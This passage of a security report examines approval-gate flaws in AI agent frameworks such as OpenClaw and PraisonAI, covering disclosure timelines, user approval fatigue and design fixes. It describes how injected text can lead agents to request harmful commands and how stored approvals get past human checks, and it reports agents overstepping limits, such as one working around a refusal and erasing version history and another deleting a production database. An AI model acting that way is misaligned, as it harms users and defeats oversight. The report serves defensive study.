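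Severity scores also obscure the person's role. CVSS has a field for whether an attack needs "user interaction", but none for whether a human safeguard failed. Positive Technologies' entry shows that the PraisonAI flaw does need user interaction, which is presumably the user's approval of the first, harmless command. This requirement lowers the score, because an attack is harder if somebody has to do something first. The user's consent therefore counts as an obstacle for the attacker, even though the flaw is that PraisonAI misuses that consent.

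### Ordinary flaws or a new kind of problem?

Zhang and colleagues call flaws in the code around the model "ordinary software faults". In their view, the difference is the authority an agent has. A missing check that might corrupt a picture in a photo-editing program can, in an agent, give a stranger's text a direct route to the user's shell, files and passwords.

There is good evidence that these weaknesses are familiar ones. Shifat and colleagues found 99 types of weakness in the advisories they studied, none specific to language models. In Shen and colleagues' data, the most common root cause, with 52 vulnerabilities, was that an application passed a model's output to a tool without proper filtering. Developers have long known not to trust text from outside a program, and the same rule applies when the text comes from a model. The fixes for the approval failures are familiar too, such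 as checking before acting and refusing requests that the software can't interpret.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* argues that agents pose a structurally different problem from conventional software, where an attacker usually has to find a mistake in the code. An agent's actions also depend on the model's output, so an attacker who influences what the model reads can make the agent request a harmful action without breaking any rule in the code. The policy check then receives what looks like a normal request. The study adds a stage called "context manipulation" to a standard list of attack stages because it found no equivalent in the original.

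The study also found that separate flaws could combine into a more serious one. Three flaws in different OpenClaw components, each rated moderate or high on its own, together allowed the model's output to trigger commands on the host. Each component relied on an assumption about the others, so reviewers who examined them separately could have missed the danger.

If this view is right, Meta's "Rule of Two" shows why failed approvals matter so much. The rule allows an agent to have at most two of three risky properties without human approval, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. *ASTELD* lists the three as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with or act on outside services.

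Many personal agents have all three, since people want them to read email, use private files and send replies. Under Meta's rule, the approval gate makes that combination acceptable. If the gate silently stops working, the agent breaks the rule even though nobody has changed its tools or permissions.

The word "structural" can cause confusion in this debate. *ASTELD* describes OpenClaw's problems as "structural, not incidental", but traces them largely to design choices such as storing passwords unencrypted and trusting every connection from the same computer. These choices affect the whole system, so fixing individual bugs won't solve the problems. But such flaws aren't new, and conventional software could have them too.

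Academic research also doesn't settle whether the controls on agents' actions work, because it has focused much more on how attackers mislead models. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, which covered the layer where an agent takes in information 14 times as much as the layer where it acts. Prompt injection enters through the first layer, while approval gates mostly protect the second.

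Zhang and colleagues' explanation is more convincing for the flaws in the advisories. A developer could fix every example in the table with established methods, although finding all the affected code might take several attempts. In *A Security Analysis*, only 11 of 470 OpenClaw advisories concerned text supplied to the model, where one would expect a new kind of problem to appear.

However, advisories are bound to favour that explanation because they record mistakes that maintainers can correct in code. Some projects, including Hermes and LlamaIndex, don't accept prompt injection alone as a vulnerability, so the 11 advisories can't show how often attackers mislead agents. Even a perfect approval gate wouldn't stop a misled agent from taking a harmful action that the rules allow or that a tired person approves.

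Approval is harder to get right than most permission checks. An ordinary check determines whether a user may perform a type of action, such as opening a file, while an approval gate has to establish that a person agreed to a particular action. Banking apps do something similar when a customer confirms a payment, but the amount and recipient describe a payment fairly completely. A shell command can do almost anything, and its effects may depend on files that the approval prompt doesn't show.

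## Time from report to fix and to public record

People can remain exposed to a faulty approval gate long after someone finds the fault, because maintainers have to write and release a fix, and users have to learn about it and install it. For OpenClaw and PraisonAI, public records give fairly good dates for when a flaw became public but rarely show how long the maintainers took to fix it.

### Six intervals in the life of a flaw

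Vulnerability researchers divide the time from report to fix and public record into intervals. The table shows six of them for OpenClaw's "allow always" flaw, GHSA-6j27-pc5c-m8w8, in which permission to use a wrapper covered any program the wrapper could start.

| Interval | When it ends | The "allow always" flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to discovery | Somebody finds the flaw | At most about three months, because OpenClaw launched in November 2025 |
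| Report to fix | The maintainers finish the code change | Unknown |
| Fix to release | Users can install a repaired version | Unknown |
| Release to advisory | The project publishes its advisory | Same day |
| Advisory to database or CVE | A wider database lists the flaw | 7 days for GitHub's database, 24 for the CVE record |
| Release to upgrade | A user installs the repaired version | Different for each user |

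The fixed version, 2026.2.22, came out on 23 February, according to OpenClaw's changelog (2026). The maintainers had already entered its number in the advisory so that they could publish the advisory once the release was available. They published it the same day, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's allow-always wrapper persistence could bypass future approvals and enable command execution* (2026).

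GitHub added the flaw to its Advisory Database on 2 March. Its automatic alerts depend on reviewed entries in that database, so for the previous week the flaw was public on the project's page but users who relied on alerts had not been told. The CVE record followed on 19 March, according to VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-29607* (2026).

Upgrading can take users much longer than any of this. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) cite research finding that large organisations can need over half a year to install a client-software update on 90% of their computers. They also cite a study of 8.4 million vulnerable computers, in which silent updates patched half the computers within 27 days, while manual updates took 41 days to patch half. OpenClaw 2026.2.22 introduced an automatic updater, but it was off by default, so most users presumably had to upgrade by hand.

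### Counting flaws that nobody has fixed yet

A study of repair times has to stop on some date, when a few flaws will still be unfixed. Leaving them out because they have no repair time makes repair look faster than it is.

Suppose a researcher follows five reported flaws. By the end of the study, maintainers have fixed three of them.

| Flaw | Days followed | Outcome | Unfixed flaws still followed just before that day | Estimated share unfixed afterwards |
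|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Fixed | 5 | 80% |
| B | 20 | Fixed | 4 | 60% |
| C | 30 | Not fixed yet | 3 | 60% |
| D | 60 | Fixed | 2 | 30% |
| E | 90 | Not fixed yet | 1 | 30% |

If the researcher drops C and E, the median of the remaining times (10, 20 and 60 days) is 20 days, even though C has already taken more than 30 days and E more than 90.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, uses this partial information. Each time maintainers fix a flaw, the researcher multiplies the share still unfixed by the fraction of followed flaws that remain. After A is fixed, four of five remain, so the share is 80%. After B, three of four remain, and three quarters of 80% is 60%. C was still unfixed when last observed on day 30, so it leaves the share unchanged but drops out of the later count. When maintainers fix D on day 60, one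 of two flaws remains, which halves the share to 30%. This is the first time the share falls to half or below, so the estimated median is 60 days, three times the figure from fixed flaws alone.

The method assumes that C is about as likely to get a fix as the flaws the researcher followed for longer. That would be wrong if, for instance, the maintainers had privately decided to ignore C.

A group of flaws has no median time to fix until at least half of them are fixed. Lbath and colleagues report that Anthropic sent 3,216 vulnerability reports directly to outside maintainers, who had fixed 165 of the reported flaws, or 5%, by November 2026. A median for those 165 alone would describe the easiest or most urgent cases.

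Survival analysis also can't include flaws the researcher doesn't know about. Maintainers usually keep a report private until they have a fix, so a list of advisories leaves out most of the slow cases. A better study would need the project's own log of reports. Figures from OpenClaw's founder suggest the log would contain few open cases. By the end of April, maintainers had published or closed about 98% of reports. Leaving out the remaining 2% would barely change a median, but the founder's totals don't include the dates needed to calculate one.

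### Dates for ten flaws

The next table gives dates for ten flaws in approval or access checks. All but one come from the OpenClaw and PraisonAI cases already described. The other is in a PraisonAI server that let anyone who could reach it start the operator's agents without logging in. Advisories usually omit the date of the private report, so the table begins with the release. A dash marks a missing date, and all dates are in 2026.

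| Flaw | Fixed version released | Project's advisory | GitHub's database | CVE record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw: "allow always" stored a wrapper (GHSA-6j27-pc5c-m8w8) | 23 February | 23 February | 2 March | 19 March |
| OpenClaw: "allow always" stored a program that can act as many tools (GHSA-gwqp-86q6-w47g) | — | 24 February | — | — |
| OpenClaw: the checker and a wrapper interpreted a command differently (GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q) | — | — | 3 March | — |
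| OpenClaw: alternative spellings of options (GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78) | — | — | 3 March | 11 March |
| OpenClaw: a wrapper got past the allowlist (GHSA-jj82-76v6-933r) | — | — | 3 March | — |
| OpenClaw: "allow always" missed an unlisted wrapper (GHSA-6pfc-6m7w-m8fx) | 28 March | — | 31 March | 28 April |
| OpenClaw: "allow always" stored the launching program (GHSA-p4x4-2r7f-wjxg) | 28 March | 29 March | 1 April | — |
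| PraisonAI: one approval covered later commands (GHSA-ffp3-3562-8cv3) | — | — | 10 April | 18 June |
| PraisonAI: server with no login (GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj) | — | — | 11 May | 8 May |
| OpenClaw: approval screen shortened commands (GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9) | — | — | — | 12 June |

Only one flaw has all four dates. GitHub's page for an advisory shows when the project published it, but databases that copy the text often leave this date out. Outside the first row, the table's only project dates come from the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-gwqp-86q6-w47g* (2026) and *GHSA-p4x4-2r7f-wjxg* (2026).

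OpenClaw's version numbers look like dates but don't always match the release date. For example, version 2026.2.22 came out on 23 February. The release date for version 2026.3.28 comes from an unofficial list, OpenClaw Hub's *OpenClaw Releases* (2026).

OpenClaw published its advisories promptly in the two cases where both dates are known, one on the day of the release and the other a day later. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked* (2026), a highly critical blog post, also found short gaps between release and advisory, from 0 to 13 days for 39 OpenClaw flaws. Its sample is incomplete, because it found only 113 advisories in early May, while Zhang and colleagues collected 602 published by mid-May.

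The three flaws with both dates appeared in GitHub's database three, four and seven days after the release. These delays may depend more on GitHub's reviewers than on OpenClaw. On 3 March, GitHub added three of the flaws in the table, including the one in GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-jj82-76v6-933r* (2026), which suggests that reviewers worked through OpenClaw's advisories in batches. Shifat and colleagues cite earlier research that found GitHub's review process can delay useful security information.

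Five flaws have both a database date and a CVE date, enough for a rough median of 17 days. The individual gaps vary a lot:

- For the option spellings, the US National Vulnerability Database published the CVE 8 days after GitHub's entry, according to OSV.
- For the first "allow always" flaw, the gap was 17 days.
- For the unlisted wrapper, it was 28 days, from GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-6pfc-6m7w-m8fx* (2026) to VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-41390* (2026).
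- For PraisonAI's reused approvals, it was 69 days.
- For PraisonAI's server, the CVE record came first, by three days.

The median leaves out flaws with no CVE date, so it understates the delay, just as a repair study understates repair time if it drops unfixed flaws. It is still close to the 18-day delay in a much larger batch. According to flyingpenguin, 39 OpenClaw advisories appeared on 17 April, and 24 of them reached the National Vulnerability Database on 5 May.

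The order of events seems to depend on who assigns the number. GitHub assigned the number for PraisonAI's server and published the record before its own reviewers had processed the advisory. The security company VulnCheck assigned the numbers for the flaws with gaps of 17, 28 and 69 days. Lutra Security shows that VulnCheck reserved and published the number for the reused approvals on the same day, 18 June, so the long delay probably came before anyone asked for a number.

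Developers whose scanners used only the Python community's advisory database would have waited even longer for a warning. The database listed PraisonAI's approval-reuse flaw on 13 July, as OSV records, 94 days after GitHub did. It listed the server flaw the same afternoon, according to PyPA's *PYSEC-2026-2904* (2026), 63 days after GitHub did.

### Errors and gaps in the records

Better dates would not be enough to measure repair times, because the records have other faults.

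Records often don't show when a flaw was introduced. OSV lists OpenClaw's "allow always" flaw as introduced in version "0", which means only that it treats every version before the fix as affected. A researcher who took this literally would date the flaw to OpenClaw's first day, even if developers had added the faulty code a week before the fix. The record for PraisonAI's server is more useful because it gives 2.5.6 as the first affected version, and a researcher can look up that version's release date.

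The date of a fix can also be hard to establish. Zhang and colleagues needed the code change that fixed each OpenClaw flaw, but GitHub's interface for downloading advisories doesn't supply it. They matched the advisories against OSV's data instead, and still couldn't find the change for 130 of the 602 advisories (about 22%). If complicated fixes take longer and are harder to trace, a study of only the traceable fixes would tend to leave out the slower ones.

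The official record for CVE-2026-37007, the CrewAI flaw, lists no fixed version and only links to a code change. Garware showed that version 1.11.1 passed his test, but he didn't test every preliminary release before it, so his work doesn't establish when users could first install a repair. The fixed version listed for PraisonAI's local tool files was one version too early, which would make the repair look faster than it was.

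A flaw may also need more than one fix. VulnCheck's *PraisonAI before 1.6.78 Tool Approval Cache Bypass* describes how PraisonAI still stored approvals by tool name alone, months after the April fix for shell commands. The time to fix for the first advisory ends in April, but approvals were not limited to what the user had seen until version 1.6.78 at the earliest.

Duplicate advisories distort both counts and dates. When VulnCheck published the CVE for the "allow always" flaw on 19 March, a second GitHub entry appeared, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-pfv5-rpcw-x34x* (2026). GitHub withdrew it about 13 hours later. The same thing happened with PraisonAI's reused approvals in June, when GitHub withdrew GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-X44P-GG67-52FC* (2026) after 21 hours. Withdrawn entries stay online to keep old links working, so a careless count would include each flaw twice. A study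 that used the duplicate's date for the "allow always" flaw would put its publication 17 days too late.

Severity scores for the same flaw also differ. The duplicate "allow always" entry lists 6.4 (medium) under version 3 of the CVSS scoring system and 7.1 (high) under version 4. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.2.22* also gives the flaw 7.1 but labels it medium. OSV, which takes its entry from GitHub's database, scores PraisonAI's reused approvals 5.5, while Lutra Security scores them 6.8. A study of whether maintainers fix serious flaws sooner would have to choose one version of CVSS in advance, because otherwise the same flaw could count as medium or high depending on the source.

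### How other software compares

The longest comparable series comes from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to vendors and publishes the dates. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories. Among flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days each year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws.

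This stability is surprising given how many more flaws people now find. CVE records rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Google even fixed Chrome flaws reported by outsiders slightly faster, with a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026 compared with 50 days from 2020 to 2023.

OpenClaw seems much faster than either. AISLE, a company that audits code with an AI system, says its system discovered, disclosed and fixed 15 OpenClaw vulnerabilities in a couple of weeks. That was about a fifth of the 73 advisories the project had at the time. If so, each fix took about two weeks at most.

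But these figures are not directly comparable. OpenClaw was only about three months old in late February, so none of its repairs could have taken 96 days. A young project will have short repair times whether or not its maintainers are diligent.

The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. Its yearly median times fall just below that limit, and they might have been shorter with a 60-day deadline. Vendors who know the deadline can schedule a fix for an ordinary update instead of releasing it as soon as the code is ready. The medians therefore measure how long vendors take when they have 120 days, which could be much longer than the work requires.

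A bulk audit produces many reports at once, so some have to wait while maintainers deal with the rest. AISLE saved the maintainers much of the work by supplying fixes as well as reports. When a project publishes 39 advisories on one day, the 39 dates in a database all reflect a single decision to publish.

How a vulnerability is reported also seems to affect whether it gets fixed. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers fixed 5% to 26% of reports sent in bulk and 58% to 94% of selected reports. Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that finds vulnerabilities, had 82 of its 87 selected reports fixed. The programmes differed in the software they examined and the quality of their reports, so sending fewer reports wouldn't necessarily raise the share that gets fixed.

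An older study of 1,396 vulnerability reports for Python packages, which Shifat and colleagues cite, found that more than half of the flaws had no fix when they became public. In Shifat and colleagues' own data, only 19% of the Python advisories had no fix. But they checked when they collected the data, while the older study checked at disclosure, and many maintainers may have released a fix in between.

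These comparisons don't show whether agent frameworks fix approval flaws faster or slower than other software. Maintainers would need to publish the date of each report for anyone to measure that.

### How quickly attackers respond

Fast repair matters most if attackers start using a flaw soon after it becomes public. The best-documented case of this in an agent framework is CVE-2026-44338, a flaw in PraisonAI that left a server without a login.

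*CVE-2026-44338* (Clark, 2026) describes activity that the security company Sysdig saw on its attack-detection systems. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026) appeared at 13:56 UTC on 11 May. At 17:40, 3 hours and 44 minutes later, an automated scanner identified as "CVE-Detector" began testing for PraisonAI. It made two passes eight minutes apart, each with about 70 requests. The first pass looked for common web server mistakes, and the second focused on AI agents.

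In one request, the scanner queried the server for its list of agents without logging in, which was enough to confirm the flaw. It didn't start any agents. Clark suggests it was recording vulnerable servers for someone to attack later with other tools. Sysdig did not observe any damage.

The figure of 3 hours and 44 minutes also depends on which record it is measured from. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44338* (2026) shows that the CVE record had been public since 13:35 UTC on 8 May. Within an hour, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had noted that a demonstration of the attack existed and tagged the project's advisory as its source. The scanner took just over 76 hours from the time the CVE record became public. That is still fast for a project that had about 7,100 GitHub stars at the time, but it would have given an attentive operator a weekend to react.

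Operators may not have been able to upgrade by then. The CVE record listed 4.6.34 as the fixed version on 8 May, but Clark writes that 4.6.33 was still the latest release in the main Python registry "at the time of publication". If he means when GitHub published its entry on 11 May, the flaw had been public for three days and most users still could not install the fix.

By 14 May, a GCVE entry also listed the flaw as exploited, with 70% confidence. The entry may refer to the same scan, since Clark's article had appeared two days earlier. In October, EPSS, a widely used forecasting system, put the chance of anyone exploiting the flaw in the next 30 days at about 0.8%.

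Clark sees the case as part of a wider trend in which attackers respond within hours, and lists three other AI tools with similar incidents. Sysdig sells software that detects attacks, so it benefits if people believe in this trend, but its date-stamped observations are still useful evidence.

Records that cover more software don't show that exploitation is getting faster in general. Lbath and colleagues found that, among flaws CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record, the median time to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24% and 30% were listed on or before the day of the record, with no trend. Public attack code appeared a median of five days after the CVE record in 2026, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

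The security company Mandiant, which Lbath and colleagues also cite, does report a large change. It found that the first known attack came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018 and 2019, but only five days after it in 2023. For 2025, it estimates that the first attack came an average of seven days before the patch. Most of this change happened before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

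These results can all be right, because scanning for a vulnerable server takes almost no effort and can happen within hours, while CISA lists a flaw only when it has reliable evidence of an attack. Attackers may also be faster than the catalogues can show. Lbath and colleagues cite demonstrations in which AI models built working attacks from public patches within hours, but they found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to such models.

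The flaw in PraisonAI's server is also not typical of approval flaws. A scanner can take only seconds to find a server that requires no login, but it can't make someone choose "allow always" in OpenClaw or approve a first shell command in PraisonAI. An attacker would usually need to get malicious text to an agent whose owner had already given that approval. Such attacks are probably slower and rarer than scans. They would also be harder to detect, because a command that ran under a stored approval could look like an ordinary mistake by the agent.

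## What follows for maintainers and for organisations that deploy agents

Even if maintainers repaired every flaw described so far, agents would still run harmful commands, because people often approve requests without reading them. A survey, an experiment and usage data from 2026 give some idea of how often this happens.

### How people answer approval prompts

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use AI coding agents. The researchers recruited participants in August and September 2026, mainly through LinkedIn and the research platform Prolific. They received 583 submissions and discarded almost two-thirds, mostly because the respondent had finished suspiciously fast. One discarded submission included an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that a language model wrote it.

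The survey asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. It found that 64% often did so for at least one type. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. The share was 61% among them and 67% among everyone else, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

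Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, but the survey can't establish the cause.

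The survey's respondents described their own habits, and they don't represent all developers. Approving a familiar, harmless action at a glance can be sensible. The survey shows that many people don't look closely, but not how often this leads them to approve something dangerous.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. This alone proves little, since most commands are safe. To test whether people catch dangerous ones, the company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

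The testers had none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it published the study when it made an automated reviewer the default. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, since the stakes were just as low at the beginning.

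Attention fades when dangerous prompts are rare. If one prompt in 2,000 is dangerous, someone who gets 100 prompts a day will see a dangerous one about once every 20 working days. On the other days, careful reading takes time and changes nothing. Wu and colleagues also cite research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, and a developer is often doing something else when an agent asks for permission.

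Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have switched off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Experienced users may be supervising agents differently rather than less. Blockchain News reports that, in a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The Decoder interpreted the study less favourably, writing that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

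Watching an agent and interrupting it works well when the agent slowly goes in the wrong direction, but badly when it runs a deletion that takes less than a second. The survey is consistent with this: 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

### Fewer and better prompts

Wang and colleagues identify six dimensions along which approval systems differ. Designers can adjust each of them, but every option has a drawback.

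| Dimension | Common options | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | A command, a batch of actions, a file change or a whole plan | A plan is easier to judge, but it leaves out the exact commands |
| How much one approval covers | One command, one tool or a whole session | Broad approval hides later actions |
| What triggers a prompt | Every action, actions that leave the sandbox, or actions that seem risky | Asking less often depends on classifying actions correctly |
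| Which answers are possible | Yes or no, "always allow", or approval with changes | "Always allow" adds permissions that people rarely remove |
| How the system reduces fatigue | Stored approvals, a sandbox or automated screening | A mistake in any of these removes a prompt that somebody needed |
| What the prompt shows | A bare question, the raw command, an explanation of the risk or a preview of the changes | More detail takes longer to read |

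Permissions tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues call this "scope creep" and found that only two products supported narrowing permissions, OpenClaw and the code editor Cursor, the latter through its administrator settings. A framework could make stored approvals expire after a month, or show users a list of everything they have allowed. Expiry would bring back some prompts, but it would also remove permissions that people had forgotten.

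Users might give more attention to requests to approve a plan than to requests to approve a command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger in them, since some of the rejections are probably requests for a different approach. An agent can also carry out an approved plan with a command the user would have refused, so the framework still needs to ask about irreversible steps.

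Another option is to ask for approval only when an action seems risky. Wang and colleagues describe a research system called RTBAS that stopped every targeted attack in its tests while losing only 2% of the agent's usefulness. In April 2026 they found no product using this approach, but Claude Code's auto mode now does something similar. A model reviews the actions that simple rules don't allow and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

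In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so adding their review would have caught very little more. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker because people may choose different modes for different kinds of work.

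Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier test, the automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. When it missed a case, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for example because they had approved something similar before. PraisonAI's stored approvals had much the same problem, although the cause there was a simple coding mistake. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode.

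### What maintainers can change in the code

One shared policy check would have prevented many of the repeated repairs in OpenClaw and PraisonAI, but only if every path called it. A stronger design would put the check in the component that runs the tools. This component would refuse any action without a valid approval or a policy decision that none was needed. A developer who forgot the check in a new messaging adapter would then see an error instead of unknowingly creating a way around the approval prompt.

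This would break existing plugins that run tools directly, at least until their authors updated them. One mistake in the shared component could also affect every user.

The shared component needs a precise record of what the person approved. The table lists what the record could contain, based on the failures in OpenClaw and PraisonAI.

| Part of the approval record | Failure it would prevent | Cost |
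|---|---|---|
| The tool, exact arguments, folder and environment settings | Approval of one command permits a different one | A small change by the agent triggers another prompt |
| The contents of any script involved | Somebody edits the script after the approval | The framework can't always identify every file a script uses |
| An identifier for the request | An unrelated "ok" in a group chat counts as approval | People have to reply in the right place |
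| The approver's permanent account identifier | Anyone in the channel can approve | Operators have to maintain a list, and work stops if the approvers are away |
| An expiry time and a number of uses | An old approval permits a new action | Long tasks may have to wait for fresh approval |

Applying all of this to every action would produce far too many approval prompts. Maintainers could require the full record for actions that are hard to undo and allow broader approvals for routine ones, such as listing files, but they would have to classify the actions correctly.

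The framework should fail closed when it can't interpret a command, reach an approver or start a required sandbox. Wang and colleagues found that every public incident in their collection involved a product that allowed everything by default. In one of them, in July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. The usage data from Claude Code suggest that some people would turn the protection off if refusals were frequent. An error message that explained how to permit one specific action might keep some users from disabling the whole check.

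A refusal also has to stop the agent from reaching the same result in another way. The Hermes user lost a project's version history because the agent did that. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, it hands the decision to a person, or ends the program if it has no way to ask anyone. This limit applies even if the model ignores the instruction.

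Maintainers can check all this by running two of the tests from PraisonAI's TypeScript advisory on every path, one to confirm that a refused action never runs and the other to confirm that an approved action runs exactly once. A framework with six messaging apps and three approval modes would need 36 tests to cover approval and refusal in every combination. Maintainers could write one set of tests and require every adapter to pass it, but they would still have to simulate each messaging service and keep the simulations up to date.

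### Searching for the same flaw elsewhere

Maintainers should search for sibling paths before they close an advisory, and automated tools can speed up the search. Zhang and colleagues derived rules from OpenClaw's earlier advisories and added them to Semgrep and CodeQL, which search source code for patterns that suggest a flaw. The table shows each tool's recall on later advisories, meaning the share of known flaws it detected.

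| Tool | Standard rules only | With the extra rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

The researchers measured recall by file. They identified the files maintainers had changed to fix each flaw, then ran the tools on the vulnerable versions. A warning anywhere in one of those files counted as a detection.

This method can overstate how well the rules work. If a fix changed line 40 of a file and the tool wrongly flagged line 900, the flaw still counted as detected. A set of rules that produces more warnings is therefore more likely to score well, whatever the quality of the warnings. The method can also miss real successes, because the cause of a flaw may be in a file that the fix didn't touch. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the measure as an approximation for comparing sets of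 rules.

They also ran the rules on OpenClaw's code as it stood in June 2026. Semgrep produced 3,473 warnings outside test files, and CodeQL produced 3,756. The researchers checked 25 warnings from each tool, and only three from each matched the kind of flaw the rule was meant to find. Those six aren't necessarily exploitable. At ten minutes per warning, checking all the Semgrep warnings would take about 580 hours.

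All six came from narrow rules, although broad rules produced the most warnings. This is fairly encouraging for a maintainer who has just fixed a flaw, because a narrow rule based on that flaw should produce far fewer warnings, and the maintainer already knows what the mistake looks like.

The extra rules are much better at finding some kinds of flaw than others. Across all 446 advisories, they helped Semgrep and CodeQL each detect nine of the ten flaws in which something changed after it was checked and before it was used. Of the 16 flaws caused by an incomplete list of forbidden items, Semgrep detected six and CodeQL eight. A list with a missing entry looks just like a complete one, so the tools have no pattern to search for. OpenClaw's list of script runners had this kind of gap, and to notice it, a human or AI reviewer would have to know what belongs on such a list.

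### Running agents in an organisation

An organisation that uses agents needs to know which frameworks, plugins and container engines it has installed, and their versions. It should follow each project's own advisory page and release notes, because database alerts can arrive weeks late and sometimes list the wrong version.

Upgrading may not be enough, because the repaired version might still apply an overly broad approval that the faulty version saved. Operators should therefore review their stored approvals after any fix that concerns how approvals are saved or applied. They can also test their own setup by refusing a harmless action and confirming that it doesn't run.

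Keeping up is hard when a project such as PraisonAI averages more than one release a day. Automatic updates shorten the time users are exposed, but new versions can introduce flaws, as happened when OpenClaw let sandboxed agents choose where a command ran. If a project releases security fixes separately from other updates, a business might install the fixes immediately and test the other updates for a few days first.

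The next step is to limit what an agent could do if approval failed completely, a principle called least privilege. An agent that summarises email, for instance, needs permission to read messages but not to delete them. Giving each agent its own account and narrow credentials takes some work, and people will sometimes have to request more access mid-task. But these limits still apply when someone approves a bad request or the framework skips the prompt.

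Organisations shouldn't leave it entirely to individual developers to decide how much autonomy agents get. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between types of work explained only 2.1%. A team could agree on which actions always need approval and which an agent may never perform.

Only 20% of the surveyed developers kept or checked logs of what their agents did. Without a log, an organisation may never notice that an agent acted without permission. The log should record which actions ran as well as which ones people approved, and it should be stored where the agent can't change it.

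The safest way to run an agent that reads email or web pages is to put the whole program in a virtual machine or container that the organisation controls, with only the files it needs. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. An isolated agent can still damage anything it is allowed to access, so the organisation also needs backups that the agent can't reach.

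Before choosing a framework, an organisation should read its security policy to see what the maintainers count as a vulnerability. If ways around the approval prompt are out of scope, as they are for Hermes, there may never be an advisory about them. Some policies also assume that everyone who can use an agent is equally trusted. A company whose departments shouldn't see each other's files would then need a separate agent for each department.

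### More useful advisories, published sooner

Maintainers could make their advisories more useful by adding a few facts that they usually already have:

- The date of the private report and the date when users could first install the fix would let anyone measure the repair time.
- The settings and platforms affected would help operators judge whether they were exposed.
- A statement that the flaw bypassed a person's decision would make approval failures searchable, which CWE labels do not.
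- A list of the other code paths that the maintainers checked would show how far the repair went.
- Instructions for after the upgrade would cover tasks such as deleting stored approvals.

Maintainers can put this information in the advisory's description, so it doesn't require a new database format. Writing it would add work for a project that publishes as many advisories as OpenClaw. A list of checked paths could also direct attackers to the unchecked ones, so maintainers should include it only after they have finished the search.

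The time for that search may be shrinking. Finders and maintainers usually keep a flaw private, or under embargo, until a fix is ready. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that embargoes are becoming less effective because AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working attack. Madhavapeddy calls for faster patches and releases.

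Open-source projects are especially exposed to this because anyone can read a code change as soon as it is public, often before users can install it. Maintainers can shorten that gap by preparing the fix in private and publishing the code, the release and the advisory together. Records of known attacks don't yet show that exploitation is getting faster overall, but a project gains little by making a fix public before users can install it.

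Searching thoroughly for sibling paths before releasing a fix leaves users exposed for longer. A reasonable compromise is to run a narrow search, which may take only hours with current AI tools, while preparing the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the first fix shouldn't wait for the search to finish.

### Reporting duties under EU law

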